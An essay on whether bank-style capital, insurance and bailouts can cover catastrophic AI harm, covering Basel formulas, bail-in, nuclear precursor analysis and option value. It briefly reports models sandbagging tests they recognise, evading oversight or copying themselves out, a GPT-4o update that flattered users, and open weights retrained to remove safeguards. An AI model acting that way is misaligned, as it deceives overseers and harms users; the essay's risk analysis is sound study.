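# Irreversible AI catastrophe and the limits of capital, insurance and bailouts

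## How bank capital absorbs losses

Prudential regulation is the rules and supervision that aim to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms able to bear their own losses, so that the failure of one does not bring down the rest. Its main tool for banks is the capital requirement, which requires shareholders to fund part of the bank's lending and investment. A few writers now want to apply the idea to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it would work for them depends on what capital does in a bank, most of which can be shown with a small example.

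### One balance sheet

*Capital Buffers* (Dagher, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, 2016) defines a bank's capital as the value of its assets minus its debts, a remainder that belongs to the shareholders. A bank with assets of 100, nearly all of them loans, might have raised 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders. It owes the depositors 92 whatever happens to the loans, but it owes the shareholders no fixed amount.

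| | Assets | Owed to depositors | Equity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| After a loss of 12 | 88 | 92 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose some borrowers default and the bank loses 5. The shareholders have lost more than half their stake, but the depositors have lost nothing and the bank opens as usual. Its equity, however, has dropped from 8% of assets to about 3%. To get back to 8%, the bank must raise 5 from investors or, if nobody will invest, shrink its assets to 37.5. In the speech *Why Bank Capital Matters* (Barr, 2022), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, pointed out that poorly capitalised banks may have to shrink like this in bad times, while better capitalised ones go on lending. This is one reason for banks to hold more capital than they need to survive.

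A loss of 12 wipes out the shareholders' 8 and leaves 4 for somebody else to bear. If nobody else absorbs losses before the depositors, they can recover only 88 of their 92, or about 96 pence in the pound. Depositors who withdraw early get everything and those who withdraw late may get very little, so all of them have reason to withdraw quickly. Such a run can make even a sound bank fail if its customers lose confidence.

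Capital is a way of funding loans. Barr warns against picturing it as cash in a vault, as talk of banks "holding" capital suggests. The bank in the example has already lent out its 8. Equity absorbs a loss because the shareholders' claim can fall to zero without the bank breaking a promise to anyone.

### Who loses after the shareholders

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have added further layers of protection between a bank's shareholders and the public. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) sets out the order in which British law imposes losses. Ordinary shares absorb losses first. The authorities can then cut the value of several grades of debt that rank below the bank's ordinary debts, or turn that debt into shares. Any remaining loss falls on other unsecured claims, such as senior bonds. The law exempts insured deposits, clients' assets and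 certain wage and pension claims.

The Financial Stability Board (2015), which coordinates national financial authorities, set an international minimum for the total loss-absorbing capacity of the world's largest banks. This capacity is the equity and long-term debt that must be ready to take losses if a bank fails. The minimum was 16% of risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier loans count for more) from 2019 and has been 18% since 2022, with later dates for banks based in emerging markets. A second minimum, now 6.75%, applies to a measure of the bank's size that does not adjust for risk.

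With such a layer, the example bank still has assets of 100 and equity of 8, but it funds itself with 10 of long-term bonds and only 82 of deposits. If every asset counts at full weight, its loss-absorbing capacity is 18%. When the bank loses 12, the shareholders lose 8 and the bondholders lose 4. The authorities then convert the remaining 6 of bonds into shares. The bank now has assets of 88, deposits of 82 and equity of 6, and its former bondholders own it. Depositors lose nothing unless losses exceed 18.

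The deposit insurance fund takes losses after the bondholders do. In Britain, it repays each depositor up to £120,000. Deposits above that limit held by households and small firms rank just below insured deposits, so they take losses before the fund does. Large companies' uninsured deposits rank lower still, alongside senior bonds. The state is the last to take losses. In 2008 it put public money into failing banks because it had no better way to keep them running.

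Governments have since designed a better process, called resolution, in which a public authority takes charge of a failed bank and either closes it in an orderly way or rebuilds it. Ordinary insolvency suits banks badly because a court-appointed administrator takes over, and payments, accounts and lending may stop for a long time or for good. *Bank failure and bail-in* (Chennells and Wingfield, 2015) describes three stages of resolution. The authority first stabilises the bank, either by transferring the essential business to a healthy buyer or a temporary "bridge" bank, or by imposing losses on shareholders and creditors as in the example above, which is called bail-in. It then restructures the business to deal with whatever caused the failure, and finally returns the firm to private owners. Creditors who end up worse off than they would have been in insolvency can claim compensation.

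The Bank of England aims for three months of planning before the weekend on which it would act. It has held the bail-in power since 2013 but, as of April 2026, had never used it, and cases elsewhere are rare. Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, nevertheless call loss-absorbing capacity a proven success, because American bank failures fell sharply after the reforms. This is weak evidence, since failures may have fallen because banks took less risk or because times were good. The decline also cannot show how the layers perform when a very large bank does fail.

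### Absorbing losses and deterring risk

Capital absorbs losses after they happen, and it also deters risk beforehand, because owners who stand to lose first have a reason to be careful. Discussions of capital tend to conflate these two functions. Barr mentions both, and uses the phrase "skin in the game" for deterrence.

The example bank shows how capital can deter a bank from taking bad gambles, before any loss occurs. If its managers are offered a gamble with even odds of adding 10 to the assets or destroying 20, the gamble loses 5 on average. But the owners have only 8 to lose, so the gamble is worth 1 to them on average, and somebody else pays for the other 12 when it fails. If the owners had instead funded the bank with 20 of equity and 80 of deposits, they would bear the whole average loss of 5 and turn the gamble down.

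Lenders could in principle make a reckless bank more cautious by charging it more. But insured depositors have no reason to do so, and bondholders who expect a government rescue have little. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. It also shows that absorbing losses doesn't always encourage caution, since a deposit insurance fund absorbs losses very well but, taken alone, makes banks less careful.

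Economists who estimate how much capital banks need often count only its ability to absorb losses. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund found that capital of 15 to 23% of risk-weighted assets would have covered the losses in most past banking crises in advanced economies, as Barr (2026) reports in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*. A World Economic Forum (2016) article recommends a range for bank capital that explicitly leaves out the likelihood that better capitalised banks would lend more prudently. If they would, a calculation from past losses overstates the capital banks need, because some of those losses would not have happened.

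Capital can absorb a loss whatever caused it. A Federal Reserve speech on capital (2023) presents this as an advantage, because regulators need not foresee the shock. But the loss must be a sum of money, and the layers that absorb it must together be large enough to cover it. Deterrence depends less on the amount of capital, because owners who would lose everything have some reason to be careful even if all they own would cover only a fraction of the damage. It does require owners to believe that the loss could happen and would reach them.

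### One year in a thousand

The best-known answer to how much capital a bank needs comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. Its 2004 agreement, Basel II, gave a capital formula to banks that estimate the riskiness of their own loans. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) explains the reasoning behind the formula.

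The formula starts from the losses a bank should expect in an average year:

expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default

Exposure is the amount borrowers owe when they default, and loss given default is the share of it that the bank never recovers. Expected losses are a running cost that a bank should cover through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is for unexpected losses, which occur in the occasional year that is far worse than average.

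To size that part, the Committee assumed a bank with a great many small loans. The private misfortunes of single borrowers then roughly cancel out, and what remains is the state of the economy, which affects them all. The formula sets the economy at a level so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and works out the share of borrowers who would default in such a year:

stressed default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

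Here PD is the ordinary probability of default, R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy, N is the standard normal distribution and G is its inverse. The solvency standard is 0.999.

For example, suppose a bank has lent 100 for one year to large companies, each with a 1% chance of default, and it loses 45% of what a defaulting company owes. Its expected loss is 0.45. For such borrowers the Committee's rules put R at about 0.19, and the stressed default rate is roughly 14%, so the bank loses about 6.3 in the terrible year. It should have covered 0.45 of that already, which leaves a capital requirement of about 5.9.

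Under the Committee's standard, a bank's losses should exceed its capital on average once in a thousand years. The Committee concedes that this might look rather strict and gives two reasons for it. Tier 2 capital, which counted towards the requirement, absorbs losses less well than equity does, and banks' own estimates are bound to contain errors. The standard therefore included a margin for both problems, but that margin may have been thin. The paper *99.9%* estimates that only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be truly loss-absorbing, and that for an average bank this part would have covered a year's losses with a probability of 95 to 99%. At 95%, a bank would fail about once in twenty years.

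Insurers in the European Union face a similar rule, with a 99.5% standard over one year. Wang (2024) points out in *How AI Challenges Prudential Regulation* that an insurer cannot work out how much capital to hold under such rules unless it knows the probability distribution of its claims. Banks have long records of defaults, but Barr still doubts that regulators or bank managers know what losses lie ahead, and he sees this as a reason for more capital. American regulators have instead been reducing capital requirements. By his count in June 2026, recent changes and proposals lower the capital required of the eight largest American banks by 6%, or $60 billion.

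Regulators don't design bank capital rules to cover the worst case. The Basel Committee considered the possibility that a bank could lose its entire loan book in one year, but judged that holding capital against such an unlikely event would be "economically inefficient". That is sensible for a bank, because in the one year in a thousand when losses exceed its capital, the excess is a sum of money that bondholders, the deposit insurance fund or the state can bear.

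### The question for AI

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), each of these three companies has a policy of tightening its safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. The catastrophes people fear from such models include a pandemic engineered with a model's help, a cyberattack that disables essential services, and AI systems that escape human control. Some writers now propose bank-style buffers against these dangers. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes "safety buffers" that consist of testing, audits and limits on deployment, with no requirement to hold money.

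The formula for expected loss is fairly easy to adapt to AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve System, multiplies the probability that an autonomous AI system takes a harmful action by the severity of the action and by how far the harm spreads. But one heading in the monograph reads "Why there is no analogue of capital". Part of the difficulty is that a bank's equity absorbs its losses before they reach outsiders, whereas an engineered pandemic would strike outsiders first.

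The example bank's loss of 12 left a debt of 4, which somebody could pay. If a harm is one that nobody can pay for, undo or learn from, capital probably can't absorb the loss, but it may still deter the risk-taking that could cause it.

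## The assumption that the system survives a failure and learns from it

Bank capital rules leave room for failure. Even under the 99.9% standard, a bank should run out of capital about one year in a thousand, and the world has enough banks for some to be in trouble at almost any time. Regulators accept this because they expect somebody to bear the losses, the other banks to carry on and the rules to improve afterwards. Writers on capital seldom spell out the argument behind that expectation, which has four premises:

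1. A court or regulator can put a sum of money on the loss and decide who bears it.
2. Some layer of loss-bearers is larger than the loss.
3. Institutions outside the failed firm survive.
4. Failures recur and teach, so the rules improve.

### Letting banks fail

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, accepts some failures as a matter of policy. It writes in its account of its approach that "we do not seek to operate a zero-failure regime". Its governing Act does not require it to prevent every failure, and the authority worries that state rescues create moral hazard. But it insists that customers keep access to the services they depend on, if necessary at another firm.

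Sam Woods, the authority's chief executive at the time, defended this policy in a speech in October 2023. He said banks hold assets worth about twenty times their capital, so a loss of 5% of assets would wipe out the capital. Regulators could prevent every failure only by banning nearly all risk-taking or bailing out every bank in trouble, and he rejected both. He accepted that a bank may fail as long as it doesn't bring down others, but he had "zero appetite for systemic financial crises".

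Two failures earlier that year had tested the policy. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, had bought long-dated bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors withdrew their money. Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks, lost its customers' confidence after years of misconduct and poor profits. By Woods's account, private investors bore the losses and the trouble did not spread far. Luck played some part, because HSBC bought Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary in time. Many of the subsidiary's customers were small technology companies that might otherwise have been unable to pay their staff on the Monday. Woods conceded that a buyer won't always appear so quickly.

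A bank's loss is easy to measure because its assets and debts are already amounts of money and the law ranks its creditors in advance. It is less certain that any group in line to bear the loss will be able to absorb it. In 2008 the banks' own capital fell short, and governments had to cover the losses as a last resort.

### Herstatt and Basel III

The best evidence that regulators learn from failures is the history of the Basel Committee, which central bank governors set up after the West German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974. Herstatt was only medium-sized, but it traded heavily in foreign currencies. According to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*, its collapse brought lending between New York banks to a standstill, and several other institutions nearly failed.

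The central banks were unharmed, and by the end of the year the central-bank governors of Switzerland and the Group of Ten, all rich industrial countries, had created the committee. In 1975 it published principles for dividing the supervision of a bank's foreign branches between its home country and the host country, according to *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. In the early 1980s, when Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts, the committee became concerned that the big banks' capital was shrinking as their risks grew. Its 1988 agreement set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets.

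That minimum was in force when the 2007–09 crisis began, yet banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too little readily available cash. The committee responded with Basel III, which raised the requirement for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It added a buffer of 2.5%, which a bank can use if it accepts limits on its dividends. It also set a minimum for capital that doesn't depend on risk weights, and required banks to hold enough liquid assets to last through 30 days of stress.

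Banks now have much more capital. The common equity of the large banks that the Basel Committee monitors rose from €1,203 billion in mid-2011 to €3,029 billion in mid-2025, according to BIS's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*. Some of this increase may only reflect the banks' growth, so the ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets is a better guide. That ratio averaged 14.0% in BIS's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024*, seven times the old minimum of 2%.

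This is real learning, but it is slow, and each crisis exposed something the previous rules had missed. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio looked strong until the bank failed, because the rules it followed did not count the fall in the value of its bonds. Woods also mentioned an exercise in which regulators asked global banks to assess the same pool of assets, and the resulting capital requirements sometimes differed by a factor of 13. Regulators also loosen rules. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the committee responsible for financial stability lowered its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly common equity, from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. That may be the right decision, and if it is wrong, regulators will probably get the chance to reverse it. They have had half a century of bank failures to learn from, and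 central banks and their records survived each one.

### Three AI accidents

An AI accident could be almost any size, and the four premises fail at different sizes. Suppose first that a widely used model stops working for two days and its customers lose $5 billion. Next, suppose an attacker uses a model to plan an attack that kills 50,000 people. Finally, suppose AI systems permanently gain control of everything people would need to stop them.

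| Premise | Two-day outage | Attack that kills 50,000 | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can put a sum on the loss and assign it | Holds | Holds in part | Fails |
| Some layer is larger than the loss | Holds | Probably fails, except for a rich state | Fails |
| Outside institutions survive | Holds | Usually holds | Fails |
| Failures recur and teach | Holds | Holds in part | Fails |

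The outage is much like a bank loss. Customers can add up their losses, contracts and courts can settle who pays, and a large technology company can afford $5 billion. After a few such outages, engineers and regulators would know a lot about preventing the next one.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that financial stability depends on trouble striking mostly one firm at a time, so that the rest can absorb the shock. That premise is weaker for AI than for banking. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year and the other 990 can help. If they all run on one model that has a 1% chance of failing, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 fail together about once every 100 years. Adding more firms does not reduce that risk. Firms could survive a two-day outage in either case, but if they shared a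 model, they could not cover one another's losses.

The argument for buffers is harder to apply to an attack that kills 50,000 people. Courts award damages for deaths, and American agencies put a value on lives saved when they assess safety rules. At $10 million a death, roughly in line with the agencies' figures, the deaths alone come to $500 billion. That is about a seventh of all the common equity of the large banks in the Basel survey, and no private fund of that size exists to pay for an AI disaster. A rich state could pay it over many years, but the money would go to relatives and could not compensate the dead. Deciding who owes it would also be difficult, since the attacker probably couldn't pay and the developer would dispute its share of the blame.

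Most countries' courts and parliaments would survive such an attack and would probably tighten the rules quickly. An engineered pandemic would strain them more than a bomb, because it would reach hospitals and governments in many countries at once. But regulators could not learn from such attacks as they do from loan defaults. The Basel formula draws on records of a great many defaults, and no society would tolerate even a few such attacks for the sake of better data.

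If people permanently lose control, all four premises fail because no institutions are left outside the disaster. Governments that survive an enormous loss can still tax, borrow, compensate people over decades and rewrite the law. Once they lose these powers, money set aside in advance no longer helps, since nobody can order its payment or spend it on repairs. Some offices and courts might continue in name, but they could not correct the rules that had failed.

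### Learning before a disaster

Regulators can also learn without a disaster, which is a serious objection to the claim that AI catastrophes would teach nothing. In a bank stress test, for example, a supervisor invents a severe recession and works out what each bank would lose in it. The Bank of England concluded from its 2025 test that British banks could keep supporting the economy in conditions materially worse than expected. Near misses, events that did little harm but could easily have done far more, also provide lessons. If the early stages of a catastrophe recur often enough, regulators can learn from them without the catastrophe itself happening.

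The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has built a programme on this idea. It looks for accident precursors, which are faults and mishaps that could have led to damage to a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method, which begins with reports that plant operators must file when certain things go wrong. A contractor screens the reports and discards about 85%. For the rest, analysts can adjust a computer model of the plant to match what had broken and calculate how likely core damage then was. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, with a stricter test for some reactor shutdowns. If it was at least one in a thousand, the precursor is "significant" and the NRC reports it to Congress. A second analyst checks each result, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on any precursor.

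A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply and has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, the operators have a 9 in 10 chance of restoring power before the core overheats. Provided the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/25,000

If one generator was already broken, the probability of disaster was 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. Both power cuts ended harmlessly, but the second was fifty times more likely to end in disaster. Something similar happened in 1996 at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, where a transformer shorted out in a storm and one generator could not supply its circuits for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the probability of core damage at about 1 in 500.

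The record suggests that the industry has learned. The NRC's list of significant precursors has more than thirty from the 1970s, twelve from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and only one since, in 2002. Its screening methods have changed, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but the fall is too large to dismiss. Lesser events have also become rarer. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts closely examined 24 of that year's 165 reports and found nine precursors. They added a tenth, a generator failure for which the plant had filed no such report. The total for the decade was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of those 74 events accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so even in a mature industry a long list of minor faults is little guide to the worst danger.

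Precursors are also useless if nobody acts on them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power and no serious harm followed. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer both investigated. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that at full power the core might well have been damaged, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, and the core suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island counted the Davis-Besse incident among several warnings that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded.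 Mehta sees the same gap in AI governance, where finding a risk does not mean anyone acts on it.

The precursor programme was itself partly a result of the Three Mile Island accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) records that a review committee had recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, but the NRC set up the programme only in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident. Three Mile Island was an accident that the industry could learn from. The commission expected it to cost between $1 billion and $1.9 billion if the plant could reopen, and the NRC and the rest of the industry survived and changed their practices.

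AI regulators could copy parts of the programme. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in which AI developers and outside testers would report warning signs, such as a model evading oversight or copying itself out of its developer's systems, to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass the reports to specialist groups with plans already prepared. Reports alone would not let regulators score events as the NRC does, because its analysts know which safeguards stand between a stuck valve and a damaged core, and roughly how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable model of the steps from an AI system that evades oversight to a permanent loss of control. Nagaraj and Lee model mathematically how harm spreads among AI agents, but they describe their numbers as illustrative and fitting them to real data as the central open problem. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately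 do worse on tests they recognise, which could hide the precursors that regulators need to see. People disagree about whether an AI disaster would come with warnings at all.

Even so, learning from precursors supports part of the fourth premise. Regulators can improve their rules without waiting for a catastrophe to recur if smaller failures resemble its early stages and somebody acts on them. This learning doesn't support the other three premises, because knowing how close a disaster came does not price the harm, enlarge the fund that would pay for it or help a government survive it. The lessons are useful mainly before the accident, when regulators can still have the valve repaired or the operators retrained.

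## Irreversible, unrecoverable, uncompensable and uninsurable harm

People give different reasons for doubting that financial buffers can cope with an AI disaster: nobody could undo the harm, society would never recover from it, no payment could make up for it, or no insurer would cover it. These are separate claims, and one can be true of a harm when the others are not.

- A harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state of affairs within a time that matters.
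- A harm is unrecoverable if society cannot afterwards return to anything like its earlier prospects.
- A harm is uncompensable if no payment can make it good, because the victims are dead, the sum is too large or no court remains to order it.
- A risk is uninsurable if private insurers will not or cannot cover it at a price anyone would pay.

A fatal car accident is irreversible, and no payment can compensate the person who died. But insurers cover such accidents every day, and society's prospects are much the same afterwards.

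Unrecoverable harm is close to what philosophers call an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A civilisation that collapsed and never rebuilt would also meet this definition.

| Case | Irreversible | Unrecoverable | Uncompensable | Uninsurable |
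|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes | Only if it leads to something far worse | Depends on what users do | Depends on what users do |
| Pandemic with a million deaths | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for most of the loss |
| Trillion-dollar cyberattack | Mostly no | No | Only if no state pays | Yes, for most of the loss |
| Slow loss of human influence over institutions | More so as time passes | Yes, if permanent | Yes | Yes |
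| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it kept on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but existing copies would keep working. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and thousands of text models altered in this way are already in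 circulation.

Publishing a model's weights may still do more good than harm. Casper and colleagues point out that outside researchers could study the safety of a near-frontier model because the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one way to judge a release, by how much risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for biological weapons work. The model scored just 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), but other open models did about as well, so by this standard the release probably added little risk. However, the standard can miss a large total risk that builds up from many small additions,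 none of which can be reversed.

### Deaths, money and influence

A pandemic that killed a million people would kill about one person in 8,000. Humanity has recovered from much worse, so the harm would be recoverable, but nothing could undo it or compensate the dead. At the earlier figure of $10 million a death, the loss would be $10 trillion. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, a thousandth of that sum.

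A trillion-dollar cyberattack could be far too large for any insurer to cover and still be mostly repairable. Companies can rebuild their systems and add up their lost sales, and a large state could borrow enough to pay them. Weil would probably call such a harm "practically non-compensable", a term he uses for extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and damages too large for any company or insurer to pay. The category suits a lawyer asking what a court could collect, but it is too broad for designing buffers, because a bigger fund would cover a trillion-dollar loss but do nothing about extinction.

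The slow loss of human influence is harder to classify, partly because control comes in degrees. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose it at one level and keep it at another, as a town might leave its bus timetable to software but still decide its own budget. They can also lose it without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite work by Kulveit and others on how economies, cultures and states could gradually stop serving human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Voters or governments could probably reverse this process early on, but later they might lack the power to. Nobody could name the day it became permanent, so an insurer would have no event to write into a policy. Money would not help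 much either, since the people affected might be richer than before and still unable to change anything.

Extinction meets all four definitions. It is uninsurable because no one would buy the cover, although an insurer could safely sell it, since it would never have to pay a claim. Bostrom (2002) makes the same point in *Existential Risks*, where he says only a fool would bet on human extinction. Whether AI could cause extinction is disputed. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios*, quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks and dismisses the arguments as science fiction. If he is right, the last row of the table describes something that won't happen, but the pandemic and the cyberattack do not depend on whether AI could cause extinction.

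### Two meanings of "irreversible"

The word "irreversible" is ambiguous. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers one reading, in which it describes how serious a harm is. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, largely because the dead don't recover. On this reading, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse, but a trivial harm hardly matters even if it is irreversible. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but preventing it doesn't require a special principle.

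The other reading comes from economics, where an irreversible decision gives up an option. Someone who commits now can no longer act on what they learn later, and this is a loss even if the decision turns out well. Sunstein argues that if the facts are uncertain, it can be worth paying to keep the option open.

Sunstein also holds that losing a species or a child differs in kind from losing money, because people do not value them on the same scale, though he does not consider either infinitely valuable. This is why a death is uncompensable even when a court awards $10 million for it.

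### The value of waiting

The argument about options goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and to a similar result that the economist Claude Henry published the same year. Arrow and Fisher imagined an authority that must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If the authority doesn't yet know what the forest is worth, it can preserve the forest now and still log it later, but it can't undo logging. It should therefore count the benefits of logging for somewhat less than a simple forecast suggests.

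Economists call the gain from waiting quasi-option value. The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, *Quasi-option value*, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best choice available now. It arises when a decision is irreversible, its results are uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting, even if they don't dislike risk.

For example, suppose a developer has a new model that is 90% likely to be safe. Deploying it now gains 20 if it is safe and permanently loses 150 if it is not. Waiting one period reveals whether it is safe, but reduces the gain from 20 to 10 because the benefits come late.

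| Choice | If safe (90%) | If unsafe (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −150 | 3 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Deploy now, with the loss held to 15 | 20 | −15 | 16.5 |

Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3, which is better than never deploying. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the developer can abandon an unsafe model before it does any damage. The option to wait is therefore worth 6. If the developer could limit the loss to 15, perhaps by withdrawing the model within hours, deploying now would be worth 16.5 and would be better than waiting. The two choices are equally good when the loss is 90. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw it, and so might lose the means of limiting a loss of 150 to 15.

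Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings information. A developer that waits, learns nothing and then deploys takes the same 10% chance of losing 150 for half the reward, and the expected value is −6. Most real tests would be informative but imperfect. A test that never rejects a safe model but misses some unsafe ones must catch more than 60% of the unsafe models for waiting to be worth more than 3. If some models deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, as Mehta reports, developers may find that rate hard to achieve.

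*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this kind of option value can never exceed the value of the information. A developer that learned the truth immediately and for free would expect 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 15 more than it would expect from deploying without knowing it. Waiting gains 6 of that 15, and the delay loses the other 9.

The case for waiting can disappear when a decision-maker can learn only by making the irreversible commitment. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows this for the release of genetically modified organisms. AI models have a similar problem, since OpenAI found out what was wrong with its GPT-4o update only after releasing it. But OpenAI could reverse the release, so it got the information without giving up the option to withdraw the update. Developers who intend to publish weights can do something similar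 by opening access in stages. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a range from access via the company's own servers, to researcher-only access, to full publication. Developers can watch what users do at each stage and stop before publishing the weights.

The answer also depends heavily on the odds. If the chance that the model is unsafe were 5%, deploying now would be worth 11.5 and waiting only 9.5. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests which found a real gain from waiting, but found that estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly mattered more. I expect the same for AI, where people disagree about the probability of disaster by far more than the difference between 5% and 10%.

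### One failure that ends the series

Developers will release many models over many years, so small risks accumulate. Under the Basel standard, a bank may run out of capital in about one year in a thousand. If AI had the same 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction, the chance over a century would be

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

With ten independent sources of risk, each of that size, it would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

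Some proposals would allow much larger risks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk from each frontier company, for example at 1% a month. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year. If three companies each reached the cap independently, the combined annual risk would be about 30%.

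These calculations assume that the risk stays the same. If it started at 1% a year and halved every year, the total would never go much above 2%. Gan's scenario assumes that safety research reduces the danger from all later models. In it, the chance of permanently losing control is 75% if development goes at full speed, and 8% under a policy that puts spare computing power into safety research. He takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The scenario still shows why the rate at which risk falls matters as much as its level in any one year.

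A 0.1% annual chance of failure is much less reassuring when failure means human extinction than when it means the collapse of a bank. Among 1,000 banks that just meet the standard, about one fails each year, and its loss is small compared with what the others earn, so an average over all the banks is a fair guide to how society will do. If 1,000 developers each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing extinction, the average developer still looks very safe, but humanity has only about a 37% chance of surviving the first year. A single failure would destroy the other 999 developers and everything they would have earned in later years, so nothing would remain to offset the loss.

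A record without disasters is weak evidence that AI is safe. If the risk of disaster were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Bank supervisors can compare good decades with bad ones, but nobody would be left to study a record that included human extinction.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by living through them, limiting the damage and changing what they did. He calls such risks endurable, however terrible they are for the victims, because humanity as a whole can recover. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it without having seen an example. He cites the first atomic bomb test, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could answer that question only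 by calculation, because a test that ignited the atmosphere would have killed them.

Bostrom allowed that milder versions of a disaster can help in estimating its risk, as small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the risk of large ones. The nuclear regulators' study of near misses relies on the same idea. But he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent, and calculations made without one can be wrong. His 2013 article draws on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg to show how much such errors matter. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and in that case the chance of disaster is one in 100. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the figure in the analysis.

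### Losses from delay

An obvious objection to giving irreversible harm special treatment is that every act is irreversible, because time runs only one way. In Sunstein's example, a couple who spend July in Greece can't spend that July anywhere else. Sunstein also doubts that a clear line separates reversible harms from irreversible ones. People can replant a forest, but it may take decades and they may not get the same forest back.

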